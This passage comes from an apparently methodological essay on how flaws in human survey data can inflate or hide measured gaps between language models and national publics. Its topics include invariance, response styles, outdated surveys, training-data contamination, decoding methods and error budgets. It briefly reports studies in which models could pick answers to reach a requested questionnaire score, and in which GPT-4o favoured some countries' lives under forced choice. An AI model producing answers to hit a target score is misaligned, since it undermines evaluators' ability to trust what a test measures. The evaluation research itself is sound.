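Real change between the surveys is unlikely to explain much of this gap, because consecutive ESS rounds differed by only 0.13 on average. The researchers attribute it mainly to differences in the questions. They found a similar gap of 0.68 between the 2018 and 2023 rounds of the International Social Survey Programme, which the same organisation ran with largely different questions. A model could therefore look much closer to a country's public, or much further from it, depending on the survey used. The same team has also used the scales to place 94 language models among the world's public.

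Ibrahim and colleagues could not run a formal test of invariance because too few questions appear in several surveys. When they dropped questions with odd response patterns in some region, the ranking of countries by how divided they are barely changed. But questions about economics and democracy worked differently enough in Africa that the team interprets comparisons between Africa and other regions only as rankings.

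### Whether failed tests matter

Welzel and Inglehart think these tests are the wrong way to judge their index. They argued in 2016 that it describes societies, not individual personalities, so the answers don't need to correlate within each person. They also see the index as a total of separate parts, so a country's emancipation score is meaningful even if the parts are unrelated, just as a decathlete's score is meaningful even if running and throwing are unrelated. They judge an index by how well it predicts other things. Across about 100 countries, their measures of values explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in economic development, cultural heritage and the quality of institutions.

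Rudnev (2016) disagreed in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, after testing a related index and finding so much non-invariance that the statistical models did not converge. Welzel (2016) replied in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* that judging measures by their internal coherence leads researchers to reject some measures that are strongly linked to the outside world.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues later argued, in *Non-Invariance?* (2021), that much non-invariance comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. Suppose half of the people in one country accept divorce and half accept abortion. If the same people accept both, the correlation between the two answers is 1. In another country, 95 percent accept divorce and half accept abortion. Even if everyone there who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, the correlation cannot exceed 0.23, because so few people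 reject divorce. The questions could therefore fail an invariance test even though people in both countries understand them in the same way.

This is a good reason not to treat every failed test as proof of a misunderstanding, but it doesn't show that the averages are comparable. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman and colleagues (2022) reply that checking an index against outside facts already assumes that its scores are comparable. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues accept that narrow use of the standard test can mislead, but use simulations and the WVS questions on choice to show that an index can have the expected correlations and still be biased. Welzel's team answered both groups in *Against the Mainstream*, repeating that non-invariance is an artefact of differences in averages on scales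 with fixed ends.

Sokolov's objection is the most relevant to comparisons with AI. Averaging over a thousand people removes random error, but not an error that everyone in the country shares, such as a common response style. If that error affects several questions, it can create correlations between them. Sokolov compared national acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality with willingness to fight for one's country. Correcting the acceptance scores for measurement error weakened the correlation from −0.50 to −0.44, so the error accounted for only a small part of the correlation.

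The dispute is mainly about whether values predict things like democracy. An index can predict democracy well even if some countries' averages are half a point too high. But any gap measured between a model's answer and one of those averages is off by the full half point. Welzel and Inglehart's defence may therefore be right for political science but give little support to a claim that a model is a certain distance from the Nigerian public.

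### Better results for the ESS values questions

The 21 ESS questions about personal values are based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each briefly describes a person, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person. Wightman and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found metric invariance for these questions, and stronger evidence that they work across countries than there is for the WVS scales.

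Metric invariance supports comparing relationships, such as whether older people care more about tradition in both Sweden and Bulgaria. Showing that Swedes care less about tradition on average than Bulgarians would also require scalar invariance. The evidence covers only the 21 questions about personal values among the 47 that Wightman and colleagues selected. The others need their own tests. Davidov and De Beuckelaer found that even the 21 work better for comparing countries that share a language.

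Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average rating over all 21 questions from each of their ratings. If one person rates every description a point higher than another does, the correction removes that difference. The corrected scores measure how much a value matters to someone compared with their other values. A researcher who uses corrected human scores has to correct the model's scores in the same way.

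### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight people give to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed it largely with data from volunteers on their website, YourMorals.org. Like the Moral Machine's visitors, these volunteers had selected themselves. Most were American, and liberals were overrepresented.

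Each concern has six questions with answers from 0 to 5, so scores run from 0 to 30. The questionnaire's website gives the average scores of politically moderate Americans as 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. Liberals tend to score higher on the first two and conservatives on the other three. But agreement raises the score on every question, so a high score could reflect either a habit of agreeing or strong moral concern. A model that answered half a point higher than moderate Americans on every question would score three points higher on all five concerns. It would look conservative if judged only on loyalty, authority and purity, and liberal if judged only on care and fairness. But its average for care and fairness would still be about 5.3 points above its average for the other three, the same gap as for the moderates.

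Tests outside Western samples have given conflicting results. In 2019, Burak Doğruyol, Sinan Alper and Onurcan Yilmaz used a short version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 30 societies. They found the same five concerns in Western and non-Western groups but with different loadings, which supports only configural invariance. In 2020, Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier tested the short version in 27 countries and found that the five-part structure did not hold up well enough to support comparisons between them.

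In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and colleagues published a revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, based on data from 25 populations. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality (people getting what they deserve). They report that it works well across cultures, based on a method that estimates countries' averages without requiring every item's intercept to be equal across countries. The revised version is a better source of human scores, but researchers cannot compare a model's score on one version with people's scores on the other.

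Researchers have used both American and international scores to judge models. In 2023 Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original questionnaire to GPT-3 and reported that its default answers were closest to those of political conservatives. GPT-3 is now obsolete, and many later studies with other questionnaires have placed chatbots on the political left. In 2025 Simon Münker compared newer models with people in 19 cultural contexts and concluded that the models understate moral differences between cultures.

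Response styles could exaggerate that flattening. If people's true averages vary between countries and each country's shared error is unrelated to its true average, the recorded averages vary by the sum of the two:

variance of recorded averages = variance of true averages + variance of shared errors

Suppose countries' true averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, and response styles add independent errors to those averages with a standard deviation of 1.5. The recorded averages will then have a standard deviation of √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5, so a model that reproduced the true differences perfectly would show only four fifths of the recorded spread. Response styles could explain why a model's scores vary a little less between countries than the recorded averages do, but not why they hardly vary at all.

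### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for agreeing style is to include both a statement and its opposite, as in the calculation above. Such pairs also help researchers tell agreeing style from extreme style, which they cannot do when agreement always indicates the same view. But few statements have an exact opposite, and statements with "not" in them confuse some respondents. Researchers who use existing surveys also cannot add questions to them.

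Anchoring vignettes address differences in standards. Respondents rate themselves and a few imaginary people, whose short descriptions are the same in every country. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced the method. For example, two people might both rate their influence over the government as 3 out of 5, but the first rates a villager who has complained successfully about dirty water as 2, and the second rates the same villager as 4. The first person therefore claims more influence than the villager, and the second claims less.

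Adjusting self-ratings with vignettes can reverse a result. According to Harvard IQSS's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, Chinese respondents rated their own political influence higher than Mexican respondents did, but the vignettes showed the opposite, because the Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counts as influence. Only part of the sample needs to rate the vignettes, which keeps the cost down. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* uses them to measure how differently people in nine European countries use the left–right scale.

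The method works only if people everywhere understand the vignette in the same way and judge themselves by the standard they apply to the imaginary person. Someone who is modest about themselves but generous to others breaks the second condition. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* found that asking people to compare themselves directly with the person in the vignette produced inconsistent and less informative answers. Vignettes also don't help if a respondent is afraid to answer honestly. Major surveys rarely include them, and Ibrahim and colleagues urge survey programmes to adopt them.

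Statistical methods can help after the survey is over. Tests of approximate invariance allow loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between countries, and Sokolov used them to find that the questions on choice were comparable. Researchers have to decide how much difference to allow, and if they allow too much, a scale can pass the test even though its averages are unreliable. When Sokolov tested the questions about elections and rights this way, the fit became acceptable only with a limit that may have been too loose. A related method, called alignment, estimates each country's average while keeping differences in loadings and intercepts as small as possible. In simulations based on the same data, its estimates correlated above 0.99 with the true averages. But the simulations assumed that the estimated model was correct, so they don't show that it describes the real countries.

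Researchers can also compare groups within a country. If a habit adds 10 points to every Egyptian's agreement, the difference between Egyptian graduates and other Egyptians stays the same. A researcher could ask a model to answer as each group and check whether its answers differ in the same direction and by the same amount. Ibrahim and colleagues found that 58 to 91 percent of the variation in political attitudes lies within countries, so there is plenty to compare. But less educated people tend to agree more with any statement, so response style may still explain part of the gap between graduates and others. A model could also reproduce the difference between the two groups exactly while giving answers far from those of either group.

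## Check how old the answers are

A survey records what people thought when they answered it, but researchers may use it to score models many years later. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, October 2026) compared six models with the American respondents to the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, who had answered nine years earlier. In 2025, Reem Masoud and colleagues scored models on dimensions of culture that Geert Hofstede built from questionnaires from around 1970. If opinions have changed since people answered, a model can look misaligned because it matches what people think now.

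| Human reference data | When people answered | Publication | A recent use to score models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's original culture scores | 1967–1973 | 1980 | Masoud and colleagues, 2025 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, original version | 2011 or earlier | 2011 | Münker, 2025 |
| Moral Machine | 2016–2017 | 2018 | Takemoto, 2026 |
| World Values Survey, seventh wave | 2017–2023 | 2020, final update 2024 | Kumagae and Kaneko, October 2026 |
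| ETHICS | 2020 or earlier | 2020 | Machidon and colleagues, 2026 |
| European Social Survey, eleventh round | 2023–2024 | 2024 | Wightman and colleagues, August 2026 |

Interview dates within one wave can also differ by years. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the final update of the seventh WVS wave added interviews done in Uzbekistan in 2022 and India in 2023. The Indian respondents answered about six years after the American ones, so a model's distances from the two countries' answers differ partly because of when people were interviewed. Some teams did their interviews during the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have affected answers about health, science or trust in government. The Myanmar team did its interviews in 2020, the year before the army seized power, so its data on support for army rule may be a poor guide to opinion there now.

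### When the eighth wave will arrive

The World Values Survey (WVS) began its eighth wave in Canada and Thailand in January 2024 and planned to finish in 2026. *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, about the South African survey, now gives late 2028 as the expected end of the whole wave. A World Values Survey (2025) call for investigators sets a target of more than 80 countries, but at the time teams in Germany, Mexico, Chile and elsewhere were still looking for money. The British team has a £1 million grant to run its survey in 2026, according to the Policy Institute at King's. In Europe, the WVS and the European Values Study agreed to work together in 2026 and 2027 (European Values Study, 2023), and the first European country started in December 2025.

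None of these documents gives a release date for the eighth wave's data. Most studies in the next year or two will probably have to keep using the seventh wave. The eighth will also mix answers from several years.

### Attitudes that move slowly and attitudes that move fast

Suppose a model gives some answer with probability *m*, while a share *p*<sub>then</sub> of people gave it in the survey and a share *p*<sub>now</sub> would give it today. The measured gap is

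*m* − *p*<sub>then</sub> = (*m* − *p*<sub>now</sub>) + (*p*<sub>now</sub> − *p*<sub>then</sub>)

The last term is the change in opinion since the survey. Old data make the gap look too large if opinion has moved towards the model's answer, and too small if it has moved away.

Many attitudes change mainly because young adults replace people who die. If 1.5 percent of adults are replaced each year, and the newcomers are 40 percentage points more likely to accept something than the people they replace, national acceptance rises by 0.6 points a year, or 3 points in five years and about 5 in eight. When an attitude changes much faster than this, many people must be changing their minds.

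Americans' trust in each other has fallen slowly. In the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, the share who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46 percent in 1972 to 34 percent in 2018, or about 0.26 points a year. Support for same-sex marriage changed much faster. Gallup put it at 40 percent in 2009, 55 percent in 2014 and 64 percent in 2017. The table shows how much of a claimed 30-point gap each change could explain.

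| Attitude | Change over five years | Change over eight years | Share of a 30-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in most people, average for 1972–2018 | 1.3 points | 2.1 points | 4% and 7% |
| Same-sex marriage, from 2009 | 15 points | 24 points | 50% and 80% |
| Same-sex marriage, up to 2025 | 1 point | 4 points | 3% and 13% |

The last row is included because support for same-sex marriage has nearly stopped rising in the United States. Gallup's figure was 67 percent in 2020 and 68 percent in 2025. Each poll surveyed about 1,000 people, so even the 4-point change since 2017 could be chance. A topic's reputation for rapid change is therefore not enough to dismiss an old survey. It is better to check a recent series of polls that asked the same question in the same country, since opinion on same-sex marriage may have kept changing elsewhere.

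Opinions about current politics can go out of date much sooner. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked at 44 questions that a weekly American poll had repeated, typically after 12 days. The earlier result predicted the later one about as well as a fresh random sample of 286 people would have. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, the typical error would be 2.9 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4/286)). Some of this is sampling error in the earlier poll.

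### Whether models are closer to older or newer opinion

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* compared models with the fifth (2005–2009), sixth (2010–2014) and seventh waves of the WVS, using 75 questions that appear in all three. For each question, the model estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option, and the researchers scored these estimates with the normalised Wasserstein distance. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both matched the seventh wave best, and their scores varied least between countries in that wave. The paper shows the averages for each wave only in a chart, so it's hard to say how large the trend is.

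The choice of countries probably favoured this result. The researchers kept only countries where a model's score on the seventh wave was within 0.02 of the score for the average of all countries' answers. That left six countries for GPT-5, including Argentina, Japan and Taiwan, and seven for DeepSeek-R1, including the United States and Germany. They dropped three models that had fewer than five such countries. Since the models missed this threshold in most countries, the rule tends to select countries where a model did unusually well on the seventh wave. Some of those good scores will be due to luck, which would not carry over to the fifth and sixth waves. Using every country, or choosing countries with half of the questions and testing on the other half, would avoid the problem.

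The prompt told models to answer "based on your understanding of how humans may respond", so the test measures what a model predicts people would say. Because the prompt did not name a year, there is little reason to expect a model to predict the opinions of 2007. A model's own stated views could follow a different pattern.

The researchers suggest that models match recent opinion because the people who rate their answers in training are living today, and because there is more recent text online. Both explanations are plausible, and if they are right, an old survey will more often overstate a model's distance from the public than understate it, at least in the countries the model matches well.

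### Hofstede's scores

Hofstede's original scores come from about 116,000 questionnaires that IBM employees in some 70 countries filled in between 1967 and 1973. Most of the questions were about work. In a 1980 book he used the answers to rate 40 countries on four dimensions: individualism, masculinity (roughly, valuing competition more than care), power distance (how far people accept unequal power) and uncertainty avoidance.

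Hofstede later added two dimensions: long-term orientation, originally based on a survey of students, and indulgence, which Michael Minkov derived from World Values Survey (WVS) data. Agreement between Hofstede's newer scores and the WVS is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate. In 2023, the consultancy that publishes the scores online replaced the individualism scores with newer estimates by Minkov and Anneli Kaasa, and the American score fell from 91 to 60. A study should say which version it used, because that revision alone could create or remove a 31-point gap.

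In 2002 Brendan McSweeney published the best-known attack on the scores. He pointed out that only six countries had more than 1,000 respondents in each of the two rounds, while 15 had fewer than 200. The first round in Pakistan had 37 respondents. He also argued that people who worked for an American computer company, often in sales or engineering, could not represent their whole nation. Hofstede had assumed that IBM staff in similar jobs differed only in nationality, and McSweeney saw no good reason to believe it.

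Hofstede replied the same year that he had never needed a representative sample. To measure differences between countries, he needed groups alike in everything except nationality, and he thought IBM's subsidiaries supplied them unusually well. He added that later studies of other groups had reproduced the differences, that the scores correlated with many outside measures, and that national cultures change slowly because their roots are centuries old.

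Later evidence supports part of his defence. In 2015 Sjoerd Beugelsdijk, Robbert Maseland and André van Hoorn used WVS data to rebuild the dimensions for two generations. The younger generation was more individualistic and less accepting of unequal power, but countries mostly kept their relative positions. Hofstede's scores may still be usable for ranking countries, but not for estimating how individualistic the Japanese are today.

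His scoring method leads to the same conclusion. The 2013 version of his questionnaire calculates individualism as

35(*m*<sub>security</sub> − *m*<sub>time</sub>) + 35(*m*<sub>respect</sub> − *m*<sub>interest</sub>) + *C*

where each *m* is a group's average rating, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of little or no importance), of job security, time for personal life, a job that family and friends respect, and interesting work. Researchers choose the constant *C* to bring the scores into a convenient range. It cancels out when they subtract one country's score from another's in the same study. It does not cancel out when they subtract Japan's published score from a model's, so that difference has no clear meaning. The other dimensions have similar constants. A sounder test would have the model answer as a Japanese and as an American person, then compare the difference between its two scores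 with the difference between the two countries.

### Training exposure

The questions or published results of old surveys have also had more time to get into models' training data, which is called training exposure. Wightman and colleagues avoided the WVS partly because they thought models had probably memorised it, but they did not test this. A model may be able to reproduce a survey question without being able to reproduce how Egyptians answered it, and the evidence for each is quite different.

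*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four English questionnaires. The researchers hid the most important word in each item and asked the model to supply it. On average, models recovered 57 percent of the words in a questionnaire on Schwartz's values, 35 percent in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 31 percent in the Short Dark Triad. GPT-5 recovered 79 percent across all four questionnaires. Models could also choose answers to produce a score the researchers requested. GPT-5 missed its target by 0.1 points on average, while random answers would miss by about 2.

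These tests probably overstate exposure, because a fluent model can guess many hidden words from the rest of the sentence. Even a model near the bottom of the ranking recovered about 41 percent of the words in the values questionnaire. When models had to write out an item from its number alone, the average result was no closer to the original than a general definition of the trait. GPT-5 did much better there as well, which is stronger evidence that it had seen the items. Exposure also depends on language. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), several models produced believable Lithuanian survey items that clearly differed from the published ones.

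Bang and colleagues tested for knowledge of results by asking 16 models to predict the answers to 961 questions from older public surveys and 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after the models were trained. They express accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would predict the result equally well. The table below shows figures for Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model. The last column gives the typical error on a question that splits people 60 to 40.

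| Questions | As accurate as a sample of | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (21 questions) | 345 people | 2.6 points |
| The six other older survey programmes | 13 to 79 people | 5.5 to 13.6 points |
| American weekly polls from after training | 31 people | 8.8 points |

The General Social Survey result looks like memorization. Models generally predict American opinion better than opinion elsewhere, but that can't explain the whole difference, because the weekly polls are American too. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 21 questions.

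There is little sign that models have learned the published numbers for most other surveys. One of the six other programmes, the dataset of Durmus and colleagues, consists of WVS and Pew questions. Even the best model was only as accurate on it as a survey of 13 to 17 people, with a typical error of 12 to 14 points. The 16 models also ranked nearly the same on old and new questions (a rank correlation of 0.98). Wightman and colleagues may well be right that models have learned the WVS questions, but these results make it doubtful that the models have memorised each country's answers.

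### Matching the published results without the pattern behind them

A model that reproduces published percentages may not reproduce much else. Zhang and colleagues trained six models on WVS answers from 20 people in each country, then tested them on other respondents from the same wave. The models' match with people's answers improved by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the models had mostly learned to give the most common answers, and their answers for different countries became much more alike. On a measure of how much answers differ between countries, people score 37.9. Every model scored above 17 before the training and below 11 after it.

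Published tables show how many people accept divorce and how many attend religious services, but usually not how many do both. Kumagae and Kaneko had models answer 100 World Values Survey questions as simulated Americans, then measured how far real respondents were from the most similar simulated one. They scaled the result so that a second sample of real people would score about 1. The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A program that drew each answer separately from the published percentages did better, at 1.16, even though it ignored all connections between questions. When the researchers corrected the models' percentages to match people's, the scores fell only to between 1.13 and 1.15. A model could therefore have the right percentage on every question and still combine answers in ways that few people do.

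If a model was trained on the published answers, it tends to look more similar to people than it is, as it does when chatbots wrote some of the answers. This matters most when the prompt asks how a population would answer, because the model can then repeat the published figures. When the prompt asks for the model's own view, its answer may not reflect those figures even if they were in its training data.

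### Newer and unpublished questions

New surveys reduce both problems because their answers are recent and not yet in models' training data. The simplest check is to compare the date the results became public with the date a model's training data end. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested four models on a survey released in February 2024. GPT-4o mini's training data end in October 2023, so they could not have included the results, but the other three models' data could have. The researchers also reasoned that a model that had memorized the results would give nearly exact figures for each country. That test could miss partial memorization, which might improve a prediction without making it exact.

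New questions do not stay new for long, because the next models may train on the results. They also cover fewer places. Most of the 250 recent questions that Bang and colleagues used come from the United States and Western Europe, and many polls ask about politics rather than values. Exceptions include the Pew survey on morality in 25 countries that Cooperman (2026) describes in *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*.

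Unpublished answers would be a stronger test. The WVS gives its national investigators the eighth-wave data before the public release. They could score existing models on those answers now, then test later models once the results are public. If the later models improved much more on the WVS than on new questions about the same topics, they had probably seen the WVS answers in training.

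## Compare the claimed gap with the error in the human data

Almost every set of human reference data has some of the flaws described so far, so finding one is not enough to reject a claim of misalignment. The flaw also has to be large enough to account for the gap. A reader can test this in five steps:

1. Calculate the human-to-human distance, which is the gap between two groups of people on the metric used for the model.
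2. Estimate the random error in the people's answers and in the model's.
3. Set a limit on each systematic error, such as a mistranslation or a response style.
4. Repeat the comparison with human data from another source.
5. See whether the claim still holds.

### How far apart people are

Libovický calculated the distances between people in six countries from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, then compared four models with the same people. The models (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, EuroLLM and one from Mistral) are now old, and small at 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The models answered 143 questions in English, German and Czech. The human samples ranged from 1,200 people in Czechia to 3,036 in China.

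Libovický rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured distance as the mean squared difference between averages. Its square root gives a rough idea of the gap on a typical question. The table compares some of the distances between countries with the Mistral model's distance from the United States when prompted in English.

| Comparison | Mean squared difference | Square root |
|---|---|---|
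| United States and United Kingdom | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| United States and Germany | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| **Mistral, reasons before answer, sampled** | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| **Mistral, number only, sampled** | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| United States and China | 0.043 | 0.21 |
| United States and Iran | 0.046 | 0.21 |
| Germany and Iran | 0.069 | 0.26 |
| **Mistral, number only, greedy** | 0.094 | 0.31 |
| **Mistral, reasons before answer, greedy** | 0.188 | 0.43 |

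When the model gave reasons before its answer, it scored either 0.022 or 0.188 on the same prompts, depending only on whether the program used sampling or greedy decoding. Sampling picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, so every run gives the same answer.

With sampling, the Mistral model was a little further from Americans than Germans are. With greedy decoding, its distance from Americans was nearly three times that between Germany and Iran, and it dropped from first to third among the four models. A researcher could also have reported a Western tilt or the opposite, depending on the decoding method. The sampled answers were closer to the United States (0.022) than to China (0.048), but the greedy answers were closer to China (0.152) than to the United States (0.188).

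Greedy decoding does badly here partly because its single answer is compared with an average, and a real person would do badly for the same reason. If Americans' answers to a typical question have a standard deviation of 0.3, the squared distance between a randomly chosen American and the American average is 0.3² = 0.09 on average, which is more than the distance between Germany and Iran. Four of the eight greedy scores against the United States, in English, were between 0.082 and 0.098, so those models were about as far from the American average as a randomly chosen American would be. A model that gives one answer per question should therefore be compared with individuals, and a model's average with the averages of other groups.

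The human-to-human distance also has to use the same metric as the model's score. When Llama 3 gave reasons and its answers were sampled, its squared difference from the United States was 0.059, within the range between countries. Its KL divergence was 1.47, more than three times the largest value between any two countries (0.44), probably because the model rarely gave some answers that are common among people. Across all of Libovický's tests, the two metrics had a correlation of only 0.47.

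The choice of countries to compare against also matters. Some of the distance between Germany and Iran may come from translation and response styles, so it is a lenient standard. Americans and Britons answered in the same language, so the distance between them is a stricter standard. Showing that a model is closer to Americans than Iranians are is weak evidence for calling it "close to Americans".

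### Random error on both sides

Random error makes a squared difference larger on average, because a miss in either direction has a positive square. If the errors in the people's answers and the model's are independent, the expected result is

true gap² + *s*<sub>people</sub>²/*n*<sub>people</sub> + *s*<sub>model</sub>²/*n*<sub>model</sub>

where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *n* is the number of respondents or runs. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and 1,000 respondents, sampling people adds 0.09/1,000, or about 0.0001. That is about 1 percent of the distance between the United States and the United Kingdom. A design effect of 2 would double it to 0.0002, which is still negligible.

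Sampling the model can add much more error. If its answers vary as much as people's, 100 runs add 0.0009 to the measured distance and 10 runs add 0.009, which equals the whole US–UK distance. Averaging over many questions does not remove this error, because every question adds a positive amount. Libovický found that it took about 100 runs to get within 0.005 of the final squared difference, and several hundred to get a stable KL divergence. Most earlier studies used between 1 and 10 runs. Researchers can estimate the added amount from the spread of the model's answers and subtract it.

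The number of runs needed depends on the model. Wightman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 77 percent of questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15 percent.

People also answer inconsistently. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people who saw the same personality item twice gave the same answer about 73 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a Qwen model and 99 percent for a Gemma model. This noise mostly cancels out in a national average but not in the spread of answers or the correlations between questions, so it matters more for metrics that use those.

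Researchers who collect their own data can measure the error by asking the same questions again. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new participants rated 30 of the original items, and another 30 people rated them with slightly different wording. The average ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.98 and 0.97. A correlation can't detect a shift that raises every rating equally, but the researchers also compared the distributions of answers and found no significant difference.

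### Error from the wording and layout of the test

Running a model more times doesn't reduce the error that comes from how a researcher words or lays out the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from the dataset of Durmus and colleagues. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. Neither change affects what the question means, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a 0–1 scale.

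They also asked models to answer as people from particular countries. With one prompt, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the distance between two countries. With a prompt they had optimised, it was 1.94 times. They conclude that people in other countries are a better guide to a country's views than the models are. The larger ratio supports this, but the smaller one may not. If 0.114 is the typical standard deviation between countries on one question, two countries will typically differ by about 0.16 (0.114 × √2). If the standard deviation within countries is 0.3, one person will typically differ from their own country's average by about 0.3, or about 1.9 times as much. Since the models gave nearly fixed answers, a real person compared with their own country might also get a ratio of about 1.94.

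Their clearest example is about the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o choose between saving people from different countries, and concluded that the model valued their lives unequally. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time when it had one. Bigman and Gray had seen much the same in people when they added an option to treat everyone equally. The forced answers are therefore poor evidence of a settled preference, though the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o is impartial, because developers may have trained it to say that all lives are equal.

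Those models are out of date, but a newer one has the same problem. Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how justifiable homosexuality is, using 29 rewordings of the instructions. Its answer differed from the original in 25 of them. Most of the changes were small, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on the 1–10 scale. But that is about 0.14 on a 0–1 scale, which is larger than the typical gap between Americans and Britons.

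A small change in a question's wording can also matter. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's words, "How important is God", the median ratio of noise to differences between models rose from 0.95 to 1.45.

Models can have response styles too. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality test and attributed most of the models' apparent personalities to response bias. A gap on a personality scale may therefore come from how the model uses the scale, how people use it, or both.

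### An error budget for systematic shifts

Suppose the true gap between a model's average answer and a population's is *g*, and a response style or a mistranslation adds a shift *b*. The measured squared difference is

(*g* + *b*)² = *g*² + 2*gb* + *b*²

With no true gap, a shift of 0.1 gives a result of 0.01, which is more than the distance between the United States and the United Kingdom. With no shift, a true gap of 0.15 gives 0.0225. Adding a shift of 0.1 in the same direction as the gap raises the result from 0.0225 to 0.0625, close to the distance between Germany and Iran. A shift of 0.1 in the opposite direction lowers it from 0.0225 to 0.0025, which nearly hides the gap.

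The examples in earlier sections show roughly how large such shifts can be. For a yes-or-no question, a change of 10 percentage points is a shift of 0.1.

| Source of error | Shift on a 0–1 scale | Squared difference if there is no true gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with 1,000 respondents | About 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Weaker answer labels push one respondent in ten up a step on a five-point scale | 0.025 | 0.0006 |
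| Unweighted American data with too many graduates | 0.026 | 0.0007 |
| Agreeing style on the democracy and economy question | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Five years of change in American support for same-sex marriage, from 2009 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Mistranslation of army rule in Vietnam | Up to 0.66 | Up to 0.44 |

A margin of error covers only the first row, which is the smallest.

A response style that affects every question does not average out in an overall score. Suppose the true gap is +0.15 on half of the questions and −0.15 on the other half, and a tendency to agree adds 0.1 to every gap. The average squared difference rises from 0.0225 to (0.0625 + 0.0025)/2 = 0.0325. Some gaps shrink and others grow, but overall the model looks further from people than it is.

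The plain difference is easier to use than its square when checking whether the data support a claim. Suppose a model's answer is 0.25 above a country's average, and the reader allows for an error of 0.1 from people's tendency to agree and 0.03 from answer labels. The true gap is then between 0.12 and 0.38. Even 0.12 is more than 0.095, the typical gap between Americans and Britons, so the data still support the claim. If the measured difference were 0.15, the true gap could be as small as 0.02, and the data would not be enough to support it.

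Adding the limits assumes that all the errors push in the same direction. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give a smaller total, but is suitable only if the errors are independent. Adding is safer because a bad translation can make people more likely to agree, so the errors may not be independent.

Readers will rarely know the right limits, but they can calculate how large a shift would overturn the claim. If the measured difference is 0.25 and the standard is 0.095, that shift is 0.155. Respondents' tendency to agree with statements probably would not cause a shift that large on its own, but a mistranslation or ten-year-old data on a fast-moving topic could.

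### Which flaws invent gaps and which hide them

Some flaws can push the measured gap in only one direction, at least under ordinary conditions.

| Usual effect | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model looks further from people than it is | Wrong labels, or labels from very few judges; too few runs of the model; one greedy answer compared with an average |
| The model looks closer to people than it is | "Human" answers written by the same model or a similar one; survey results in the training data; leaving out disputed items or questions that models refuse; averages that merge groups with opposite views |
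| Either | Self-selection and refusals; places the interviewers missed; careless answers; forced choices; mistranslation; response styles; old answers |

Like AI-written answers, wrong labels can therefore weaken one claim and strengthen another. They could explain why a good model scores only 85 percent, but they make a score of 98 percent harder to dismiss.

A flaw in the human data can make the gap between people and a model look larger or smaller, so the reader needs to know which it did. For example, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content moves people's answers closer to those of a model that agrees with a statement and further from those of a model that disagrees. If the direction of the error is unknown, the claim has to hold in both cases.

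### Whether answers hang together as people's do

Libovický also tested whether models combine answers as people do. For example, someone who wants a larger role for religion may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The test calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, across respondents for each country and across runs for each model. The self-correlation distance measures how much two of these tables of correlations differ, by combining the squared differences between their corresponding entries.

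The self-correlation distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between countries, and from 1.17 to 2.13 between the models and the United States when the prompts were in English. The Mistral setup with the best match on averages (0.022) had a self-correlation distance of 1.62. Its correlations were much stronger overall, with a combined size of 2.80 compared with 1.66 for Americans. Even if the pattern of correlations had been identical, that difference in strength alone would have produced a distance of 1.14 (2.80 − 1.66), which is larger than the distance between any two countries.

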